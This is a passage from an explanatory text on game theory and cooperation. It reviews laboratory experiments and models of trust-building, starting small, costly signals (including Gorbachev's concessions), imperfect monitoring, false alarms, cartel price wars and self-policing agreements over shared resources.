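To study the other two kinds of learning, Dal Bó and Fréchette used almost 46,000 first-round choices to compare what happened in one supergame with how the same person began the next. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their last partner had done so, and six points more likely if the last supergame had lasted 15 rounds instead of five.

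The effect of length is good evidence that experience itself changes behaviour, because chance alone decides how long a supergame lasts. It is less clear what people learn from a long one. Most already know how many rounds to expect. When Dal Bó asked, 71 per cent gave exactly the right answer for a δ of 0.5 and 56 per cent for 0.75. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that long supergames either change the estimates of the minority who misjudge the length or lead people who know the odds to value cooperation more after seeing it pay. Their data can't separate these explanations.

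The effect of the last partner fits with people learning whom they are likely to meet. In the six-game experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that it was largest, at 34 percentage points, in the game with R at 40 and δ at 0.75. Cooperation there started only ten points above the break-even share, so information about other players was especially useful. But people who have just met a cooperator may also be in a better mood, or may have learned how much a cooperative supergame earns, and their choices alone can't rule out these explanations.

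The best evidence that people learn about the population they are playing in comes from an experiment that recorded their beliefs. David Gill and Yaroslav Rosokha had 394 students at Purdue University play 25 supergames with the same payoffs as the six-game experiment and a δ of 0.75. Instead of choosing round by round, each student picked one of ten complete strategies at the start of each supergame. In the first and last supergames, students also estimated how many of the others had chosen each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. In a 2024 analysis, Gill and Rosokha found that meeting a cooperative partner made people more likely to cooperate and more optimistic about others.

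When cooperation paid well, it was broadly stable over the 25 supergames in this experiment, but it rose in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. The Purdue students had already played ten practice supergames against themselves and spent five minutes testing strategies against each other. Some of the rise in ordinary experiments may therefore come from people learning how the game and its strategies work. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this is only a possibility.

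In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) used the same data to study how people reason about one another. In their model, a level-1 player assumes the others pick strategies at random and chooses a good reply. A level-2 player assumes the others are level-1 players and replies to them. The researchers needed data on both beliefs and choices to tell the levels apart, because a player at either level might choose to always defect.

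| Beliefs and choices fit | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 15% | 8% |
| Level 2 only | 20% | 33% |
| Both levels | 35% | 26% |
| Neither level | 31% | 34% |

With experience, fewer students fitted only level 1 and more fitted only level 2. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test were also more likely to be level 2 than level 1, though they were no more likely to cooperate. Gill and Rosokha interpret the change as a move towards deeper reasoning. However, a student who had watched 24 partners play would also stop believing that people choose at random, and might look like a level-2 player without having reasoned any further. The experiment recorded beliefs only in the first and last supergames, so it can't show which happened. In the last supergame, about 60 per cent of the students fitted either both levels or neither.

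## How can parties that distrust each other begin?

Parties that distrust each other can begin with a small first step. The stakes must be low enough for a trustworthy party to risk being cheated, but high enough that an untrustworthy party would rather cheat at once than wait for a bigger gain. In theory such a step always exists, but the range of stakes that works narrows as trust falls.

The problem arises because each side knows its own preferences but can't see the other's. Suppose Ann has stag-hunt preferences, so she will cooperate if she is confident that Bob will too. But Bob may have prisoner's-dilemma preferences, in which case he will cheat her however confident he is. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) built a model of this problem. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set it out with these payoffs:

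| Outcome for the player | Trustworthy player | Untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Defects on a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a defector | −1 | −1 |

Being cheated hurts both kinds of player equally, but only an untrustworthy player gains by cheating a cooperator.

Ann's trust in Bob, t, is the probability she assigns to his being trustworthy. If they play once, and trustworthy players cooperate, Ann expects 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from defecting, so cooperating is better only if t is greater than one-half. If t is 0.2 for both Ann and Bob, they both defect even if both are trustworthy. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which states that want only to be safe end up in conflict because they wrongly distrust each other.

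### The right size for a first step

Kydd solves this by adding an earlier round with different stakes. All the first-round payoffs are α (alpha) times those in the table, so if α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second. Suppose that trustworthy players cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy players defect. Each player then knows whether the other is trustworthy, so two trustworthy players can safely cooperate in the second round. This plan works only if neither kind of player would gain by acting like the other kind. The table gives each player's expected total over both rounds when t is 0.2.

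| α | Trustworthy player cooperates or defects first | Untrustworthy player cooperates or defects first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 or 0.06 | 0.22 or 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 or 0.10 | 0.10 or 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 or 0.16 | −0.08 or 0.32 |

The first round distinguishes trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones only at the middle value of α. When α is 0.3, so little is at stake in the first round that an untrustworthy player cooperates in order to cheat in the second. When α is 0.8, a trustworthy player is too afraid to cooperate.

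The limits follow from each player's gains and losses. An untrustworthy player who cooperates in the first round gives up α, whatever the partner does, but can then cheat a trustworthy partner in the second. This gains 2 with probability t, so cheating at once is at least as good when α ≥ 2t.

A trustworthy player who cooperates first gains α if the partner is trustworthy and loses α if not. The player also gains 2 in the second round if the partner is trustworthy. Cooperating is at least as good when

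αt − α(1 − t) + 2t ≥ 0,

which becomes α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t) when t is below one-half. First-round cooperation is therefore a reliable sign of trustworthiness when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Trust (t) | Lowest α | Highest α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Yoder and Haynes's predictions for their experiment agree with this formula. When t is one-third, for instance, they expect a clean separation at an α of 0.8 or 1, but not at 0.6. At exactly 2, a trustworthy player is indifferent, and Yoder and Haynes predict defection.

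The range moves down as trust falls, partly because distrust also discourages cheats from waiting. An untrustworthy player who waits for the second round may find that the partner is untrustworthy too. The less likely a trustworthy partner is, the smaller the stakes needed to tempt a player to cheat at once. The range has a width of 4t²/(1 − 2t), which is above zero whenever t is, but it soon becomes very narrow, and the players must know t to find it. If Ann and Bob choose an α of 0.22 because they believe t is 0.1, but it is really 0.15, an untrustworthy player will cooperate at least some of the time, because the range for 0.15 starts at 0.30.

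First-round cooperation within this range is a costly signal, an act that a trustworthy party will take but an untrustworthy one would lose too much by imitating. Below the range, untrustworthy players sometimes pretend to be trustworthy, much as selfish players imitate tit-for-tat in the 1982 reputation model of Kreps and colleagues.

### Too cheap or too dangerous?

Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, doubt that states can find such signals. They argue that a state with no higher authority to protect it must assume the worst about its rivals. Yoder and Haynes summarise the objection as a "Goldilocks problem". When states are frightened, any concession large enough to be convincing is too dangerous even for a peaceful state. But if exploitation is difficult, a hostile state can make the same concession without much risk, and will do so to lull its rivals.

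Kydd replies that these dangers define the two ends of a range, and that some stakes always lie between them. A rational state that sees its rival take a step of that size can't go on assuming the worst. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, but note that it might still describe how people behave. They tested this with 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates.

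The participants played between 24 and 43 two-round games per session, each with a randomly drawn partner. In every game, a computer gave each player one of the two sets of payoffs, scaled so that the second round paid between nothing and a dollar. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done and could earn 50 cents by guessing the partner's type.

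The signal worked in the direction the model predicts. As the first-round stakes rose, untrustworthy players stopped cooperating sooner than trustworthy ones. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when α was 0.2, but nearly 85 per cent when α was 2. Seeing a partner cooperate also raised players' trust more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

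But players cooperated much less than the model predicts. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their actual cooperation rate was highest when α was 0.6, at just over 40 per cent. When two-thirds of partners were trustworthy, the rate peaked at 54 per cent. When only one-third were, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1.

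Trustworthy players defected 43 per cent of the time across all the conditions where cooperating first was the better choice, and bad luck and sensible caution don't fully explain this. With trust at two-thirds and α at 0.6, for example, cooperating first earned them 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for defecting. Joint defection in both rounds is also an equilibrium, so defecting would have been right for a player who expected everyone to defect, but the others didn't all defect. The trustworthy players who defected were also worse at judging their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they identified the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players who had cooperated themselves.

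Yoder and Haynes take this as limited support for offensive realism as a description of some people. The result that low trust hurts is less damaging to Kydd's theory than it may seem, because the theory already implies that fewer first steps work when trust is low. The shortfall at intermediate stakes is more serious, because players knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments never do, and so should have found the right step more easily. But students playing for a dollar have less reason to think hard than a government does, so officials might come closer to the model.

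### Raising the stakes step by step

Most relationships last longer than two rounds, so the parties must also decide how fast to raise the stakes. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) studies partnerships in which both sides choose how the stakes change over time. It finds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate, however pessimistic they are about each other at first, if they start with small enough stakes.

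If the stakes rise too quickly, however, an untrustworthy partner will wait for higher stakes before betraying. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses this in a game between a manager, who sets the stakes in each round, and a worker, who either cooperates or betrays the manager. A betrayal ends the relationship. The worker's gain from betrayal is proportional to the current stakes, and only the worker knows how large it is.

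For example, suppose that δ is 0.9 and that betrayal earns Bob 20 times what he would earn from one round of cooperation at the same stakes. Cooperating for ever at steady stakes is worth only ten rounds' earnings, so he will betray Ann at some point. If the stakes are now 1, he can betray her now and earn 20, or earn 1 in this round and betray her in the next. Waiting is worth more if the next stakes are above 19/18, a rise of about 5.6 per cent. If Ann raises the stakes by that limit each round, she needs 43 rounds to raise them tenfold. If betrayal were worth only 11 rounds' earnings, Bob would wait for any rise of more than about 1 per cent. The hardest people to expose are therefore those who are only slightly too tempted, because even a small rise in stakes is enough to make them wait.

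In Kydd's game, by contrast, the stakes can rise four- or fivefold in one step when t is 0.1. An untrustworthy player who waits in that game risks being cheated first, whereas Bob can wait safely because Ann cannot betray him.

The parties may also be unable to stick to a slow schedule. If every untrustworthy worker betrayed the manager in the first round, the manager would trust all those who remained and want to move straight to full stakes. Untrustworthy workers would foresee this and wait to betray the manager. Grim trigger has the same problem, because both players would want to abandon the punishment once it began. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* sets aside such changes of plan and finds that untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Hua and Watson looked for plans that the manager would never want to change. As the rounds become very short, these plans converge on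 a single path, with stakes that start low and rise gradually to their maximum. This path exists for any mix of workers that includes some trustworthy ones.

Companies seem to reason similarly when they deal with unfamiliar suppliers. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) bases a model on the trial orders that firms in rich countries place with possible partners in poorer ones. But a trial order tests a supplier's competence as well as its honesty, so the practice is only partial evidence for the theory.

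### Do people choose to start small?

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested whether starting small helps people cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In each round, a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The tokens a player could keep always totaled ten over the two rounds, but a computer varied how they were split between the rounds. The researchers relied on players' own preferences, since some people will cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same, even though cheating pays more.

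Pairs earned most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first (an α between one-half and two-thirds). When the first round was worth less than half as much as the second, more people cooperated in it, but their cooperation predicted their next choice less reliably.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, then let players choose how to split the stakes between the two rounds. Each player in a pair proposed a split, and the computer picked one of the two at random. Sixty-six students at the University of Wisconsin took part, with a new partner for each game in most sessions. The best split was almost the same as before, but students did not see this at once. In the first six games of the 20-game sessions, 61 per cent put more at stake in the first round, and only 36 per cent started small by putting more in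 the second. In the last six games, 54 per cent started small. In a 40-game session, the share starting small rose from 45 to 64 per cent.

Over the last ten of the 20 games, pairs who chose the stakes earned about 10 per cent more than pairs whose stakes the computer had set. Among games with fairly even splits, the difference was about 19 per cent. Cooperative people may be more likely to ask for such splits, but their choice also seems to have influenced their partners. Students who proposed a fairly even split sometimes saw the computer pick a different one that was also fairly even, so they could tell that their partner had similar plans. In the last ten games, these students were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate at first than students whose partner had clearly wanted a very different game. The effect did not appear across all 20 games, so students may have needed time to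 learn what to infer from a proposal.

### When caution costs more than it saves

Parties that start small give up some of the benefits of cooperation while they test each other. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, measured this loss with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A sender decided whether to trust a receiver, who could then honour the trust or cheat, and the game continued with a probability of 0.75 after each round. Senders could choose low, medium or high trust in the gradual version, but only high trust or none in the all-or-nothing version.

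One in eight receivers was a computer that always honoured trust. In one pair of games, another three in eight were computers that always cheated. The table shows the share of receivers that had to be trustworthy for high trust to pay in the all-or-nothing version. It also gives a score for the players' joint earnings, where 0 means their earnings with no trust and 1 means their earnings if senders always chose high trust and receivers always honoured it.

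| Game | Share needed | Score, gradual | Score, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Cheating hurts senders more | 26% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Cooperation gains senders less | 33% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation gains senders less, with three cheating computers | 33% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically reliable. In the last game, high trust was so risky that few senders tried it, and the option of low trust allowed some cooperation to start. In the baseline game, most senders chose high trust when low trust was not an option. Adding low trust let them hold back, and joint earnings fell.

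The senders were not necessarily wrong to be cautious. In the baseline game, their own earnings did not differ reliably between the two versions, while receivers earned less when trust was gradual. Some of the receivers' extra earnings in the all-or-nothing version came from cheating. When a receiver cheated on high trust, the sender got 0 and the receiver 80, so their joint earnings were higher than when a receiver honoured low trust, which gave the sender 32 and the receiver 22. The case for starting small is stronger than in this game when betrayal destroys value, as a surprise attack does, instead of moving it from one side to the other.

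### Osgood's unilateral steps

In Kydd's game, both sides take the first step at the same time. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one state in the Cold War should go first. It would announce a series of small concessions and carry them out on schedule, whether or not its rival had promised anything in return. Each concession should be easy for the rival to observe, and none should weaken the state's own ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The state would invite the rival to reciprocate, and would make larger concessions if the rival did. If the rival tried to take advantage, the state would resist firmly and then return to the plan.

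Kydd's payoffs show a weakness in this idea. If the rival is certain not to match a first step, a state that takes it loses α, whether it is trustworthy or not. If the step later wins the rival's cooperation on the larger issue, either type of state gets 2, the trustworthy one by cooperating and the untrustworthy one by cheating. Both types have the same reason to take the step, so the rival learns nothing from it.

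A unilateral step is informative if it harms an aggressor more for some other reason. A state with no plans to invade loses little by giving up tanks and bridging equipment near a border, but an aggressor loses the means of attack. Yoder and Haynes mention other examples from the literature, such as investing in mainly defensive weapons and passing up easy chances to expand. Osgood's safety rule makes steps less frightening for the state that takes them, but it also rules out some of the most convincing ones. His answer was to persist, since a long series of small concessions may add up to a loss that an aggressor would not accept. This works only if the rival waits for much of the series before lowering its guard.

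### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991, came close to carrying out Osgood's plan, and Kydd applied his own theory to the same events. Trust was very low at the start. In 1981 US President Ronald Reagan had said that Soviet leaders reserved the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat".

Gorbachev's early gestures had little effect. In August 1985 he stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and could resume at any time. In the model's terms, the step was too small to be reassuring, because a hostile government could easily have taken it too.

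The Soviet Union gave up much more in later steps. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, it agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Soviet troops finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989, and later that year Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. An expansionist government would have lost a great deal by giving up these positions. Western leaders came to trust him, and the two sides signed large arms treaties in 1990 and 1991. Forsberg (1999) argues in *Power, interests and trust* that we can understand the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust.

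The order of events fits the theory less well. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. The missile treaty was then five months old, but the troop cuts and the changes in Eastern Europe had not yet happened. The treaty is also an imperfect measure of trust, because its inspections made trust less necessary.

Changes inside the Soviet Union may explain why American opinion moved so early. Gorbachev freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, and then allowed freer speech and some private business. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later recalled that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Reforms like these avoid much of the Goldilocks problem because their advantages and drawbacks depend mainly on what happens at home. A leader who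 wants them can therefore make very large changes without giving a rival much to exploit. The rival can still learn something about the leader's foreign policy if leaders who want such reforms are also less likely to want expansion, although domestic reform is less closely tied to expansion than tanks are to invasion.

A simpler explanation for the concessions is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race. If any Soviet leader would have had to cut spending, the cuts were a weaker signal of good intentions. Economic trouble explains the troop cuts and the retreat from Afghanistan fairly well, but it explains Sakharov's release and freer speech less well, because they saved no money. Since Soviet weakness and reform happened at the same time, one case can't show how much each contributed to the concessions.

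Even a convincing signal reveals only the intentions of the people in power. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but if it had succeeded, the West could have inferred very little about the new leaders' intentions from Gorbachev's six years of concessions.

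## How well must each side see what the other does?

A player doesn't need to catch every defection. If the future matters enough to the players, a one-in-nine chance of catching each defection can deter cheating. Mistaken accusations do more damage than missed defections, because they lead honest players to punish each other.

In game theory, monitoring is the information a player gets about the other side's past moves. The grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ g/(1 + g), assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that Bob sees every defection before the next round. In practice, he may miss a defection, see it late or think he saw one that never happened.

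### Missed defections

Suppose Bob plays grim trigger but notices each defection only with probability q, and never suspects Ann wrongly. If she defects once, she gains g. With probability q, she then loses cooperation worth 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) now. Honesty is at least as good when

g ≤ q × δ/(1 − δ), or q ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ.

Ann can't escape this by cheating repeatedly, because she faces the same gain and the same risk each time. When g is 1 and δ is 0.9, q must be at least 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent a round. In the game with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and δ = 0.75, q must be at least 22 per cent. If R is 32 instead, q must be at least 86 per cent, because the future cooperation at stake is worth much less.

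The formula applies to cheating that Bob can't infer from his own payoff, such as a hidden stockpile. Here q is the chance of detecting cheating by the method Ann would choose. If inspectors find 90 per cent of violations at declared sites and none elsewhere, she will cheat elsewhere, so q is zero.

### Late detection

Now suppose Bob always discovers cheating, but can respond only k rounds after it starts. Once Ann has cheated she can't avoid punishment, so she may as well defect until it comes. She earns 1 + g for k rounds and nothing afterwards, for a total of (1 + g)(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good when (1 + g)(1 − δ^k) ≤ 1, which becomes

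δ^k ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g at 1, the lowest δ that supports cooperation rises quickly with the delay:

| Rounds before Bob can respond (k) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A delay in detecting cheating can cancel the benefit of meeting more often. Governments that meet twice a year instead of once might raise δ from 0.64 to 0.8. But if cheating takes a year to discover, they gain nothing, because the delay k is then two meetings and 0.8² is 0.64.

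An uncertain delay in noticing cheating deters it better than a fixed delay of the same average length. With g at 1 and δ at 0.9, a fixed delay deters Ann only if Bob notices within six rounds. If he instead has an 11 per cent chance of noticing in each round, he takes nine rounds on average, yet Ann still has no reason to cheat. The chance of early discovery matters a lot to her because she would lose many rounds of cooperation. This is a reason to prefer surprise inspections to scheduled ones.

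### False alarms

Suppose both players hear an alarm with probability q when one of them cheats, and with a smaller probability f when both are honest. They respond to any alarm by defecting for ever. Cooperation now survives each honest round only with probability 1 − f, so it is worth V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − f)). A defection gains g and costs δ(q − f)V. Setting the gain no higher than the cost gives

q ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ + (1 + g)f.

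When g is 1, each percentage point added to the false alarm rate raises the detection rate the players need by two points. If δ is 0.9 and false alarms occur in 10 per cent of honest rounds, the players must catch 31 per cent of defections, compared with 11 per cent when there are no false alarms.

An alarm can easily pass this test and still lower the players' payoffs. If it catches 90 per cent of defections, grim trigger deters cheating, but the first false alarm, which comes after ten rounds on average, ends cooperation for good. The players' average payoff, weighted by δ, falls from 1 to 0.53. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) describes a game designed for an experiment, in which each player's move has a 10 per cent chance of being misreported. A single bad report about either player triggers the punishment, and grim trigger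 would give the players only 0.37.

Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation more easily, but after a mistake, two players who both use it take turns retaliating. The next mistake can either restore cooperation or lead both to defect. If errors are random and the game is long enough, the two players spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the errors are.

*Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) describes two repairs that theorists have proposed. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a high payoff (T or R) and changes it after a low one (P or S). If one of two win-stay-lose-shift players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. The rule's weakness is that it cooperates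 every second round with a partner who always defects.

### Price wars that nobody deserves

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled temporary punishment among firms that secretly agree to limit their output. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and a low price could result from either cheating or weak demand. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) explains that the firms keep output low while the price stays above a threshold. When the price falls below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then limit output again.

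In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. They fight the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't trigger one. No firm gains by keeping its own output low while the others increase theirs.

The length of the punishment should therefore be just enough to deter cheating. For the alarm described above, with a 10 per cent rate of false alarms, a 90 per cent detection rate and a δ of 0.9, the choices are:

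| Response | Average payoff if nobody cheats | Largest g it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Defect for ever after one alarm | 0.53 | 3.79 |
| Defect for five rounds after one alarm | 0.73 | 2.15 |
| Defect for two rounds after one alarm | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| Defect for one round after one alarm | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Defect for ever after two alarms in a row | 0.93 | 0.55 |

If g is 1, two rounds of punishment are enough, and the players keep 85 per cent of the value of cooperation instead of 53.

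Economists have tested the model on the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel of the 1880s. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, a 1994 study by Glenn Ellison found that the railways kept prices close to the monopoly level between price wars, and identified several events that set off the wars. But he estimated that the punishments were too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which should not happen under the model. The cartel seems to have understood that it needed temporary punishments but misjudged how severe they had to be.

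False alarms also make it risky to respond quickly. A faster response leaves a cheater less time to profit, but when monitoring is noisy, it also means acting on less evidence. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long players in a laboratory market had to wait before changing their output. They found that the advantage of reacting quickly disappeared when the players had only noisy information about prices.

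### Why private signals are harder

The alarm and the market price are public signals, because both sides see them and each knows that the other does. If Ann sees a public signal that triggers punishment, she expects Bob to defect in the next round, so she does best to defect as well.

A private signal is one that only the player who receives it sees. Suppose Bob plans to cooperate until he gets a bad report about Ann, and Ann is sure he hasn't had one. If she then gets a bad report about him, she knows it is wrong because he must have cooperated. Bob doesn't know she received it. If she punishes him, he will probably get a bad report about her and start punishing too, so she would rather ignore it. But if Ann ignores bad reports, Bob can cheat safely. When errors in the two players' reports are independent, no plan in which both cooperate with certainty and then punish bad reports can be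 an equilibrium.

Theorists have found two ways around this, and both need some randomness. In the first, each player chooses at random, with set probabilities, whether to start with grim trigger or always defecting. Ann is then unsure of Bob from the start, so she can learn something about him from a bad report. In the second, each player uses a form of generous tit-for-tat, tuned so that the partner earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. Ann then has no reason to deviate from the plan, whatever she thinks Bob has seen. Both solutions are delicate, and two governments seem unlikely to agree on either.

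Making the signals public is simpler. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research showing that trade associations and joint sales agencies help cartels by collecting and sharing information. Cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins worked hard to let members see one another's sales. Members that had sold too much could then compensate the others by buying from them.

### How much does noise reduce cooperation?

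Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the quality of a public signal in an experiment with 240 students at Ohio State University. The payoffs were T = 28, R = 25, P = 16 and S = 15, which made g only a third, and δ was 0.9. After each round, both players saw a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The number included random noise, and more noise made it less informative. The table rescales payoffs so that 0 is the payoff from joint defection and 1 is the payoff from joint cooperation.

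| Typical size of noise (standard deviation) | Highest equilibrium score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |
| One-shot games | 0 | 0.42 |

People cooperated less when there was more noise. By the last supergame, 85 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of the three games where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 41 per cent in the other three. The theory predicted too much cooperation when signals were clear and too little when they were poor, partly because many people in this experiment cooperated even in one-shot games. At the highest noise level, where a defection changed the number far less than chance did, people cooperated about as much as in those one-shot games.

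Smaller errors may do little harm. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated games in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In most sessions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. When the partner got 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds in the last four repeated games. When the partner got 4, 5 or 8, they cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 per cent, respectively.

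Fudenberg and colleagues also tried lower error rates in the most generous version:

| Error rate | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in all rounds | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |

An error rate of 1/16 didn't reduce cooperation, apparently because people became more lenient (slower to start punishing) and more forgiving (more willing to cooperate again afterwards). Many wrote that they didn't punish a first defection because they assumed it was a mistake.

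With an error rate of 1/8, a player who defected only after two defections in a row could expect 29.7 points per supergame against the mix of strategies people used, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for always defecting. An estimated 23 per cent of people still always defected. Some of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn how much it could earn.

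Leniency invites a partner to defect in every second round. Very few people in the experiment tried this, but rival states might. Errors offer some protection. A rule that punishes only after two bad rounds in a row lets each player defect once safely if there are no errors, but when errors can happen, an accident in the next round would trigger punishment. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that grim trigger with this two-round delay is an equilibrium of their most generous game when the error rate is between about 3 and 28 per cent, but not when there are no errors. FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016.

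### Public and private signals compared

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette ran the most direct comparison of public and private signals, with 206 people at New York University. Both g and ℓ were 0.36, and δ was 0.9. Some people saw their partner's true move. The others got a report that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and either both players saw both reports or each saw only the report about the other. The experimenters kept the expected payoffs the same throughout and added equivalent random variation when moves were visible. These are the results for the last four supergames, except for the third column, which covers a larger set of choices:

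| Monitoring | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in all rounds | Cooperated again after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% | 41% |
| Public | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Private | 61% | 46% | 47% |

Despite the theoretical difficulty, people cooperated as much with private reports as with perfect monitoring. They found it slightly harder to coordinate, with partners making the same choice 66 per cent of the time with private reports, compared with 71 per cent with public ones. An estimated half of the players used lenient strategies with either kind of imperfect report, compared with a third with perfect monitoring. In the published version of the study, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise.

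The conditions favoured cooperation. The temptation to defect was small, and the players knew the error rate. After every supergame they also saw the full record of moves and reports, so they could learn how often a bad report had been false, whereas parties to a real agreement may never find out.

Two smaller studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette review suggest that private monitoring can also fail. In an experiment with only 16 participants, Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder occasionally replaced players' payoffs with a low number, which made it look as if the other player had cheated. People cooperated 68 per cent of the time when the experimenters later revealed these changes, but only 21 per cent when they did not. In an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama, 78 per cent of people cooperated in the first round when private reports were 90 per cent accurate, but 44 per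 cent did when the reports were 60 per cent accurate. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that about 43 per cent would have cooperated in a one-shot game with the same payoffs, so the less accurate reports may not have helped at all.

Matsushima and Toyama's results also count against the generous tit-for-tat solution. With less accurate reports, players would have to react more strongly to each one to keep their partners cooperating, but in the experiment they reacted less. Cooperation was 51 percentage points higher after a good report than after a bad one when reports were accurate, and 17 points higher when they were inaccurate. Reacting less makes sense if a player is trying to judge what the partner probably did, but it weakens deterrence when defection is harder to detect.

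### Agreements that the parties police themselves

In all these games, the only way to punish a partner is to stop cooperating, which in a larger group also hurts those who kept the agreement. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, point out that fishers, herders and farmers who share irrigation water often solve this problem without an outside authority by making commitments, watching one another and penalising anyone who breaks a commitment.

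The published version of *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) reports experiments that tested the parts of such an arrangement separately and together. Players shared a resource that gave lower returns when the group used it too heavily. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could not talk, but players could repeatedly pay a fee to fine one another. A third set talked once and could then use fines.

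In the version with the strongest temptation to overuse the resource, groups without talk or fines earned about a fifth of the possible net return. One conversation raised this to just over half, and repeated conversations raised it to almost three-quarters. Fines alone made people use the resource less, but the groups lost more in fees and fines than they gained from using it less. Groups that talked, agreed on a plan and chose their own system of fines did best. They earned about nine-tenths of the possible return, even after paying for the fines, because they seldom needed to use them.

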